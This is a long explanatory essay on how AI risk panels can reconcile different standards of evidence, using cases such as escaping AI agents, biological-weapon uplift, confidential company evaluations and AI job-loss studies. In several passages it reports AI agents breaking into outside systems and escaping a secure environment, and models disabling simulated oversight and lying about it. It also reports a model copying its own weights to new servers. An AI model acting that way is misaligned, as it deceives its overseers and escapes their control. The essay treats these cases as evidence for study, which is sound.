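# Reconciling different standards of evidence in AI risk assessment

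## Why experts on AI risk disagree about what counts as evidence

AI risk assessment means judging what harm artificial intelligence may do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Governments and international bodies often give this work to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who have to produce one assessment. Each member has a standard of evidence, a set of often unwritten rules for what counts as evidence, how much each kind counts and how much is enough. Members with different standards can disagree even before they compare their estimates of the risk.

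The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have both examined the claim that advanced AI agents could escape their operators' control. AI agents are systems that act over many steps with little human supervision, for instance by writing and running code. Governments initiated the report, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and its members are 40 experts from all regions. In September 2026 the panel released its first brief, on a break-in by AI agents, with a press release titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together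 in 2026*.

### What each group would ask to see

Many empirical social scientists would ask for a documented harm, meaning recorded damage that investigators can attribute with stated confidence to an AI system. They would want to know which agent did it, what its operator had done to prevent it, and who suffered. They have had a case to examine since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. A careful social scientist would still ask what caused the Hugging Face break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity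 practices, but it worries more that current training methods can leave agents with aims of their own and a readiness to knowingly break safety instructions. Both may be true, but if carelessness explains most of what happened, the event is weak evidence that agents could escape a careful operator.

Many engineers would ask for results from a designed test, such as a benchmark, a controlled experiment, or a red-team exercise in which testers attack the system as a hostile user would. Bengio and colleagues collect several results that bear on escape. When experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In one laboratory study, experimenters presented a model with code and weights (learned parameters) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Models of that period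 could not reliably complete other steps that self-replication requires, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. An engineer would ask how often each behaviour occurred and under what instructions. An engineer might also put the burden of proof on the developer. An agent that nobody has tested for escape would then not be presumed safe, and the developer would have to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

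Researchers on catastrophic risk would accept both kinds of evidence, but would also use a forward-looking argument, which reasons from stated premises to a conclusion about AI systems or conditions that do not yet exist. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument: as AI systems become more capable, they will be better able to pursue long-range goals without supervision, and those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, in part because gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Proponents support the step about goals with cases in which a system learned something other than what its designers intended. In an example that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The argument therefore rests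 partly on test results, but none of them come from the systems its conclusion is about.

### Where the three standards come from

Social scientists have learned to distrust causal stories that merely sound right. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) gives an example from AI research. Designers of "explainable AI" built a field of methods on the assumption that people would work better with a system if they could see reasons for its outputs. Experiments with users later found that explanations can make people rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. The founders of AI ethics had another reason to start from recorded damage, because their field gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm.

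*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies this standard strictly. It ranks "observable" risks such as bias, job loss and concentrated power above "speculative" ones, and argues that claims of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, lack empirical support. Such a ranking quickly goes out of date. For example, at least part of the claim about escaping agents went from speculative to observable in the summer of 2026.

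Engineers are used to designs that look sound on paper and fail in use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made their case in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses. He argued that nobody began with a general principle of turbojet safety; engineers refined the designs over decades, and a better turbojet is a safer one. The analogy depends on people surviving the failures and learning from them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, challenged that condition on the same podcast, saying that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but get no second chance with an existential risk.

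Researchers on catastrophic risk built their standard of evidence around Yampolskiy's problem, because nobody can observe a catastrophe first and then prevent it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns of the opposite error, the belief that the past already contains the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that people and machines write structured accounts of how AI systems might fail and what harm would follow, but admits that such methods are still at an early stage and that institutions hardly use them. The social scientist's complaint also applies to this proposal, because a detailed account of a failure can be coherent and still be wrong.

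### How well a discipline predicts a standard

These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, are both computer scientists. The most direct evidence comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how useful different methods were for studying four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. Some methods involved human subjects, such as trying an intervention with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. In the fitted model, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, rated the methods with human subjects 0.74 points more useful than those without. That margin was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, though the difference for governance researchers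 was not statistically significant.

A researcher's discipline has a modest effect on which methods they prefer. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for human methods than sociotechnical researchers did, but asking about a future risk instead of a current one weakened the preference by about as much (0.33 points). The groups also overlap, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. One of the sharpest criticisms of benchmarks in the interviews came from a technical researcher in industry, who complained of an "obsession with a single metric" that lacked construct validity, meaning it did not measure what people took it to measure.

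The survey is only an indirect guide to mixed panels, because most of its respondents came through one conference and it compared research with and without human subjects, rather than evidence from recorded harm and evidence from argument. Still, it gives no reason to guess a colleague's standard of evidence from their job title.

Experts may also disagree because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. The survey concludes that explaining those concepts better would help, but the correlation could equally arise because people who find the arguments unpersuasive stop reading them.

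### Admission, weight and sufficiency

Experts who argue about evidence are often answering different questions. Courts separate three such questions. A judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence, the jury decides how much to believe it, and the law sets how sure the jury must be to convict. A panel on AI risk faces the same three questions. Its admission rule determines which sources and kinds of evidence it will consider. Weight is how much an admitted item should change the panel's view. Sufficiency is how much evidence, taken together, is enough for a finding or for action. The action threshold is the strength of evidence, or the probability, at which a decision-maker should act.

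Suppose three members of a panel hear about the model that copied weights to new servers, and each replies that there is "no evidence" that agents could escape. The first means that laboratory behaviour does not count as evidence about deployed systems. The second would count it, but gives it little weight because the experimenters set up the opportunity. The third finds the study convincing and means only that it does not justify restricting a useful product. A better-designed replication might persuade the second member, but it would not move the first and would have little effect on the third, who is thinking about restrictions.

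Experts can agree on which studies to admit and how much weight to give them, but still disagree about whether the evidence is enough to justify action. Two experts may both put the chance of a serious escape within ten years at one in a hundred, yet disagree about what to do because one is more worried about imposing a needless restriction and the other about failing to prevent a disaster.

### An attempt to locate the disagreement

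Truong and colleagues tried to find out where arguments about AI risk diverge. Their original study, from December 2025, used 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and other public figures. Two language models independently broke each argument into premises of five types (current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements), and a third reconciled their answers. The models also supplied premises that a speaker had left unstated, assuming the speaker was trying to be coherent. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for "root" divergences, which are conflicts between premises that do not depend on any earlier conflict.

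The original study compared 1,118 pairs on extinction and found disagreement in 1,072. A September 2026 revision compared 9,182 pairs and found disagreement in 7,526. In the revised analysis, causal claims account for 37 percent of the conflicts over extinction, forecasts for 25 percent, current facts for 19 percent, value judgements for 16 percent and definitions for 3 percent. Current facts make up 39 percent of the premises speakers cite in these pairs, about twice their share of the conflicts, while forecasts make up only 11 percent of the premises.

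Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argued that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable speculation because they contain no testable hypotheses. He added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the arguments contradict themselves by imagining a machine powerful enough to destroy the world that a bug could still derail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described a scenario in which developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet, and a system that can find security flaws escapes through one. It then moves to a machine that people watch less closely and improves itself there until it can kill everyone.

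The analysis found four conflicts between the two men. They disagreed about whether such arguments have testable content and whether the escape story is coherent, and these disagreements led to the other two, over the forecast and the definition of science. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree in part over "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence", although they seem to be arguing over what will happen. Andreessen's complaint about testability would exclude the argument altogether, whereas his demand for extraordinary proof would admit it but set a very high bar, so answering one objection does not answer the other.

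That conclusion rests on a reading of one pair, and the study cannot show how common such disputes are. None of its five types of disagreement covers disputes about evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The study counts this pair's dispute over testability as factual, but elsewhere, when the models labelled a conflict "epistemic", the researchers reclassified it as a value judgement. Yudkowsky and Andreessen were also speaking in separate interviews. The models classified Yudkowsky's scenario as testable because it was specific, but Andreessen could fairly answer that a specific story is still not a test. The podcast guests in the original sample were about 88 percent men. Guests also perform for an audience, and may concede less than members of a panel, who have to sign a common text.

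### The evidence dilemma

Time pressure makes sufficiency the hardest of the three questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early risks ineffective or even harmful interventions, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. People who accept only documented harms as evidence are choosing to wait, perhaps without realizing it, because for some risks the evidence appears only when the damage occurs. Those who accept an argument alone as sufficient will act earlier, but sometimes the argument will be false. Scholars of AI policy disagree about which of these errors a call for "evidence-based" policy encourages.

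Judgements about whether AI agents can escape human control can change quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Seven months later the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the July break-in involving Hugging Face. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because people stopped the July incident and the February assessment had reserved "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The panel discussed the incident separately from possible futures. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated its own uncertainty as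 a sign that agents will stay controllable.

A mixed panel can address these disagreements one at a time. Its members first state the claim, including whether it concerns marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. They then agree on a rule for admitting evidence. They grade documented harms, test results and forward-looking arguments separately, and record the grades and their reasons in an evidence profile, a table for that one claim. They combine the grades into one finding using a weight-of-evidence convention, a rule they have agreed on for this purpose. After reaching the finding, they decide whether it meets an action threshold, then settle any remaining disputes and have someone check the work.

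## Stating the claim and deciding what evidence to admit

"AI could help novices make biological weapons" combines five claims: (1) a model has the relevant expert knowledge; (2) people without training can get that knowledge out of it; (3) what they learn helps them more than the tools they already had; (4) that help is enough to get them past the remaining obstacles, such as finding materials and acquiring practical skill; and (5) someone carries out an attack. A panel needs to assess these claims separately because different kinds of evidence bear on each.

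| Link | Documented harms | Test results | Forward-looking arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model has the knowledge | Investigators of an attack could find out what a model supplied | Expert-written exams and red-team exercises | Needed for models that nobody has built yet |
| Access: novices can obtain it | Investigators could find out how the attacker got past safeguards | Attempts to defeat a model's safeguards | Forecasts of when freely downloadable models will match today's best |
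| Added help: novices do better than with existing tools | Weak, since one case cannot show what the attacker would have managed otherwise | Trials comparing novices with and without the model | Extrapolation from today's trials to stronger models |
| Remaining obstacles: the help is enough | An attack would show that at least one person overcame them | Partial, since nobody can safely test the whole route | Reasoning about which obstacles information can remove |
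| Harm: someone carries out an attack | Conclusive, but too late for prevention | None | Assumptions about motives and models of how disease spreads |

Foiled plots and attacks that involved no AI do not fit the first column, because they are not documented harms from AI, but they can still supply premises for an argument. For example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make effective biological weapons in the early 1990s, although it had money and scientifically trained members. Its failure suggests that serious obstacles remained at the time, but not that they will stay serious for people with better help.

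The evidence is weaker for later links in the chain. Bengio and colleagues support the first link with their finding that AI systems can provide expert-level information relevant to biological weapons. On access, they found that safeguards were improving but users could still sometimes get around them. Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several developers could not rule out that their 2025 models would help novices. Bengio and colleagues found it "difficult to assess" how far material barriers still hold people back. When an engineer thinks researchers have demonstrated the risk and a social scientist sees no evidence of it, the engineer may be thinking of the first link and the social scientist of the last.

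When a panel splits a claim into links, its members may rate every link as likely and forget that the whole chain can still be unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. They may also forget the people the claim leaves out. For example, trained biologists face fewer obstacles than novices, so a finding that novices gain little from AI would not settle whether specialists gain a lot. The panel should list such related claims and say that it has not assessed them.

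### Marginal risk and its baseline

The claim that a chatbot gives a novice added help is a claim about marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what already exists. Much of what a novice could learn from a chatbot is also in libraries and on websites, and a panel that ignored this would blame AI for dangers that existed before it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case and asked researchers to establish the existing risk and defences first. They concluded that the research of the time was insufficient to show how much risk openly released models added.

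The usual objection is that nobody has settled what to compare a model with. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, used the internet as the baseline. The few studies then available gave no clear evidence that AI made it easier for malicious actors to obtain pathogens than the internet did. A year later, developers added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Models had become more capable by then, but the burden of proof had also shifted from people who assert that AI adds help to people who deny it. The same inconclusive trial could therefore support both the 2024 statement and the developers' precaution.

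The internet baseline also changes over time. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group that uses today's internet already gets some help from AI. A developer may prefer to compare its new model with the best model already on the market, since holding back one product achieves little if a rival sells an equivalent. This is reasonable for a single release, but it can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose ten successive models each raise a novice's chance of completing some stage by one percentage point over the model before. Each release looks almost harmless, but with the tenth model, the novice's chance is ten points higher than it was with the tools available before the first.

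A panel can avoid part of this dispute by stating the baseline in the claim, including who the novices are, what tools they would otherwise use and as of what date. For example, the claim might be that "an AI system on sale in 2027 gives people without biological training substantially more help than the search engines of 2022 did". If members need to advise on particular releases as well as on AI as a whole, they can report results against both a fixed baseline and a moving one. They may still disagree about which baseline matters more, but they will no longer mistake that for a disagreement about the trial results.

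### What makes a source good enough

The simplest admission rule would accept only peer-reviewed work. Reviewers catch some errors, and the rule is easy to apply without favouring anyone's conclusions. But it would exclude much AI research, because researchers usually publish first as preprints (papers posted before peer review), and a model may be obsolete by the time a journal publishes a study of it. Bengio's interim report therefore also admitted high-quality unreviewed sources and gave six criteria for judging quality. A source should be an original contribution that advances the field, and it should have influenced other scientists. Its authors should engage comprehensively with the existing literature, discuss possible objections in good faith, describe their methods clearly and discuss why they chose them, and point out the methods' limitations. The list is open-ended, and the report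 does not specify how many criteria a source must meet.

An incident record does badly on this list. Suppose a database editor records a fraud in which criminals cloned an executive's voice, giving the date, the sum lost and a link to a news story. The entry is original in a sense, but it hardly advances a field. It doesn't discuss the literature, objections or method, and few scientists will read it. Yet it may be the best available evidence that the fraud happened.

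A company's report on tests of its own model is better evidence, because it usually describes the tests and some of their limitations, and other researchers often read it closely. But these reports tend to cover earlier work thinly, and a company has little reason to raise objections to its own product. In biology, the company may also have to withhold the test questions for safety, which prevents outsiders from judging the method.

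A published philosophical argument could satisfy all six criteria whether or not its premises are true. The argument about AI systems' goals that Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise has a large literature, and its defenders have answered many objections. Anyone can inspect its method, which is the reasoning on the page.

The criteria therefore rank the three sources in roughly the reverse of the order many empirical social scientists would choose. They are good criteria for scholarly papers, but a mixed panel also has to consider material that was never meant to be a scholarly paper. The criteria also omit who paid for the work and whether anyone has repeated it, which a reader of a company's report would want to know.

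Separate entry conditions for each stream would work better. An incident record could enter if it has an identifiable source and enough detail for someone else to check it. A test report would need to say who ran the test and describe enough of the procedure to show what the test measured. An argument could enter if its author states the premises separately, so that panel members can reject one without rejecting the whole argument. These are low bars, but the panel still has to grade whatever it admits.

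### Future risks, preprints and company research

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on emerging risks, admits different kinds of evidence for different claims. Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that may arise from future AI capabilities, they also rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This approach admits the arguments that researchers on catastrophic risk use. It also makes a concession to sceptics by acknowledging that the evidence is uneven and identifying gaps where uncertainty is high.

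The authors used only evidence published before December 2025. Any long report needs a cut-off date, but in a fast-moving field the date can matter as much as the quality criteria. This cut-off excluded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which did more than any paper to change the discussion of escaping agents. The requirement that evidence be published also excludes anything a developer shows to outsiders in confidence.

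The report series uses an asterisk to mark references to industry work, meaning that an AI company published the source, or that the source is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for a for-profit AI company. In the 2026 edition, the reference for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an asterisk, while the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, has none. The reference for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, also has none, although Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed it. They published the work in the journal *Nature*. A source without an asterisk may therefore still come from industry.

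Marking research as company-produced is better than excluding it. Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and they hold most of the data on how people use it. In 2025, several added biological safeguards because of their own tests. But developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and Bengio and colleagues note that they have incentives to keep important information proprietary. A panel can consider whether a finding serves the company's interests. A company that reports a danger in its own product, and pays for safeguards as a result, is more believable than one that reports finding nothing. This guide is imperfect, because evidence that a model is dangerous also shows that it is capable, which may appeal to some customers and investors.

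Preprints pose a practical problem because they change. The revised version of Truong and colleagues' podcast study, for example, compared about eight times as many pairs of arguments on extinction as the original. A panel that admits preprints should record the version it read and check for a newer one before publishing.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Some of the most relevant evidence is confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives deep access to outside evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions.

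METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, is the most ambitious product of this approach so far. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluators analysed internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. The data included training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

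The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives their uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. They were confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. Chan and Huamani report that the evaluators also gave two warnings. The speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher.

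Readers cannot check the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a strong reason to want a second reader, who might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

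A panel that accepted only public evidence would face a different problem, because that evidence can be incomplete in ways that make progress look slower than it is. The same evaluators compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about benchmark scores. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the scores of internal models rule that out.

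A panel has to read the terms of access for each review, because they differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal version of the risk report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". The absence of redactions may only mean that they saw little that Anthropic wanted to hide. In an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators tried to mark each conclusion that non-public evidence had informed, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

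The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has tested the limits of such confidentiality by asking Anthropic for the full acceleration report. On 4 December 2026 Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material from the public but did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

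Byrne's distinction is useful for a mixed panel. A trade secret can be safe with a few readers who promise not to share it, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing a panel altogether. Details that could help someone make a weapon justify tighter limits, perhaps restricting access to a small group of members with security clearance. Anthropic's agreement with the findings should count for little as confirmation, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a finding that its research has doubled in speed may attract investors even if it worries regulators.

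If no member can see the evidence, the panel could follow the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies causes of cancer and relies on publicly available studies. Under that rule, the panel could cite the published assessment but not the material behind it. A reasonable compromise is to admit the evaluators' conclusion as expert testimony and record what the evaluators saw, who could veto or redact their report, and why the company withheld evidence. The panel should not grade the conclusion as a test result, because no member has seen the test.

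### How the IPCC left out the ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has learned how a rule about which evidence to admit can distort a headline number. In 2001 it projected that global sea level would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. The IPCC had calculated the two ranges differently, but a casual reader could easily conclude that the worst case had improved.

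The 2007 range left out a process that worried many glaciologists, the rapid acceleration of glaciers that carry ice into the sea. Ice sheets lose ice through this flow as well as through surface melting. In the years before the report, scientists had seen glaciers in Greenland and on the Antarctic Peninsula speed up abruptly, and the models of the time could not reproduce this. The report included ice flow at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003, but no rapid acceleration after that, explaining that "a basis in published literature is lacking". It estimated that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in proportion to warming. It added that larger values could not be excluded and that the process was too poorly understood to give an upper bound.

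All of this was in the summary for policymakers, and the projections table included a warning. The authors could also argue that any higher figure would have been a guess. But a range is easier to repeat than the paragraph that qualifies it, and people took 59 centimetres as the worst case, though the authors had never presented it that way.

Later that year, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues criticised the result in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science*. They argued that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to play down uncertainty about how the ice sheets behave, and that policymakers anchor on the numbers they are given. They said the IPCC should have given observations, evidence from past climates and theory a weight comparable to that of computer models, and made more use of formal surveys of expert judgement. Their complaint was partly about what evidence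 the IPCC admitted. It had discussed the accelerating glaciers, but only evidence that fitted into a model could change the published range.

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed participants and studied IPCC documents for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They found that new observations had made the IPCC's authors less certain about West Antarctica, but they also traced the missing projection to how the IPCC had chosen its writing groups and how those groups worked together.

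A looser rule would not have fully solved the problem. Another volume of the same 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the environmental group WWF that had not been peer reviewed. The IPCC had to disown the claim in 2010. Its procedures allowed such sources if authors checked them critically, but the check had failed. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that reviewed the IPCC that year, recommended that it flag unreviewed sources in its reports, much as the *International AI Safety Report* later did with company research.

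In 2021 the IPCC changed how it handled ice sheets in its sea-level projections. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, relative to the 1995 to 2014 average, counting only processes in which it had at least medium confidence. On the same graph, it drew a dashed curve that included faster ice-sheet processes. It wrote that this curve was not part of the likely range, but that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. It estimated the curve using a structured survey of experts and a single ice-sheet model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. Both sources were too uncertain for the main range, but with a separate curve the IPCC no longer had to choose between including them there and giving no figure at all.

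A panel on AI could copy this layout. For the claim about novices and biological weapons, the main finding would state what tests of existing models support. A separate entry, labeled low confidence, would cover models not yet built and set out the premises of the argument. Conclusions that depend on confidential evidence could have their own entry. An official reviewing next year's rules for laboratory suppliers might need only the main finding, but one deciding whether to build vaccine factories, which take years to complete, would also have reason to read the low-confidence entry.

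## Grading evidence of documented harm

Researchers who insist on documented harm often do so because they have seen public attention drawn away from it. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models, partly for fear of losing control of them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present". They pointed to exploited workers, large amounts of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Later that year, in *Scientific American*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also cited wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. They complained that much AI research is impossible to reproduce and is shielded by trade secrecy, and urged policymakers to rely on scholarship about actual harms.

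The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams shows what some people value in evidence of documented harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him for stealing watches after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. They held him for about 30 hours. Anyone who doubts the story can read the police file. The failure was specific, and so was the remedy. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition match alone. Starting with documented cases gives a panel with limited time a way to choose among the many AI disasters people can imagine, and it makes people like Williams harder to forget.

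### Four questions to ask of a recorded harm

A panel can grade the evidence for a documented harm by asking whether the harm occurred, whether the AI system caused it, how common it is, and whether the finding applies to other places, people and systems. The panel grades the evidence for each answer separately as strong, moderate or weak.

For Williams, the evidence that the harm occurred is strong because official records confirm the arrest. The evidence that the software caused it is a little weaker. Police would have had no reason to suspect him without the match, but poor police work also contributed, since they relied on a security contractor who picked his photograph from a line-up after watching only the video. His case cannot show how common such arrests are, since that would take counts of both wrongful arrests and searches. It also doesn't show what happens in cities where police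 use different software or stricter rules.

The grade for the whole stream depends on the claim. A sensible rule is to take the lowest grade among the questions relevant to it. For "Face recognition has contributed to a wrongful arrest", only the first two questions are relevant, and Williams's case supports the claim well. For "Face recognition often leads to wrongful arrests", the third question is also relevant, and one case gives the claim almost no support.

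### Bradford Hill's viewpoints on causation

Cause is usually the hardest of the four to grade. Epidemiologists often begin with a 1965 lecture by Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer. Hill offered nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal. He asked how strong the association is, whether different researchers find it in different places (consistency), whether the exposure leads to one particular outcome (specificity), whether the exposure comes before the harm (temporality), and whether more exposure brings more harm (gradient). He also asked whether a mechanism is plausible, whether the conclusion fits what else is known (coherence), whether removing the exposure reduces the harm (experiment), and whether similar causes have similar effects (analogy). He did not intend the viewpoints as a checklist, and wrote that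 "none can be required as a sine qua non".

Gradient and experiment suit AI best, because companies log how much each person uses a product and switch features on and off. Governments sometimes cut off access too. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. This let the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compare the output of Italian programmers with that of programmers in neighbouring countries.

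Temporality is easy to establish for a single conversation but hard for a technology that spreads over several years while much else changes. Consistency needs care because products change but keep their names, so a 2023 study and a 2026 study of "ChatGPT" may concern very different systems.

The strength of an association is a less useful guide for AI than it was for smoking. Hill trusted the link with lung cancer partly because smokers died of it at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, and a hidden cause would need an effect about as large to explain that. AI may raise the risk of a common misfortune such as unemployment by only a few percent. A hidden cause could easily produce an increase that small, but with so many users it would still affect a lot of people. Specificity is a poor test for a general-purpose technology. Plausibility and analogy deserve the least weight, because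 people can tell a plausible story for almost any effect. For example, AI could make inexperienced workers more attractive to employers by helping them perform like experts, or less attractive by doing their tasks.

### Has AI cost young people jobs?

Economists have tested those two stories on employment records, and their results seem to conflict. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a large employment gap for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that a language model could do or speed up. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports effects close to zero in Denmark. Results are more mixed in the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) and Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative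 artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026).

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, and the same age group in other occupations | Employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace |
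| Humlum and Vestergaard | Surveys of Danish workers linked to official records, to December 2024 | Adopters and non-adopters of chatbots within 11 exposed occupations | Any effect on average earnings or hours is smaller than 2% |
| Banque de France | French hiring since late 2022 | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
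| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian employment, November 2022 to December 2025 | Jobs more and less exposed to AI | Employment generally grew whatever the exposure |

The American figure of 19 percent measures how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations fell behind their employment in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. Total employment of this age group in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, so some of the people missing from exposed jobs may have found other work.

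Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, but several of the results point towards AI as a cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against causes that would affect a whole occupation. The losses are concentrated where people use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Removing technology firms from the data, or allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, makes little difference to the results.

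In the researchers' main regression, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimate to 9 points, which was only marginally significant. The larger estimate is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because controlling for education then removes part of AI's effect. The smaller one is closer to the truth if the pandemic damaged the training of recent graduates.

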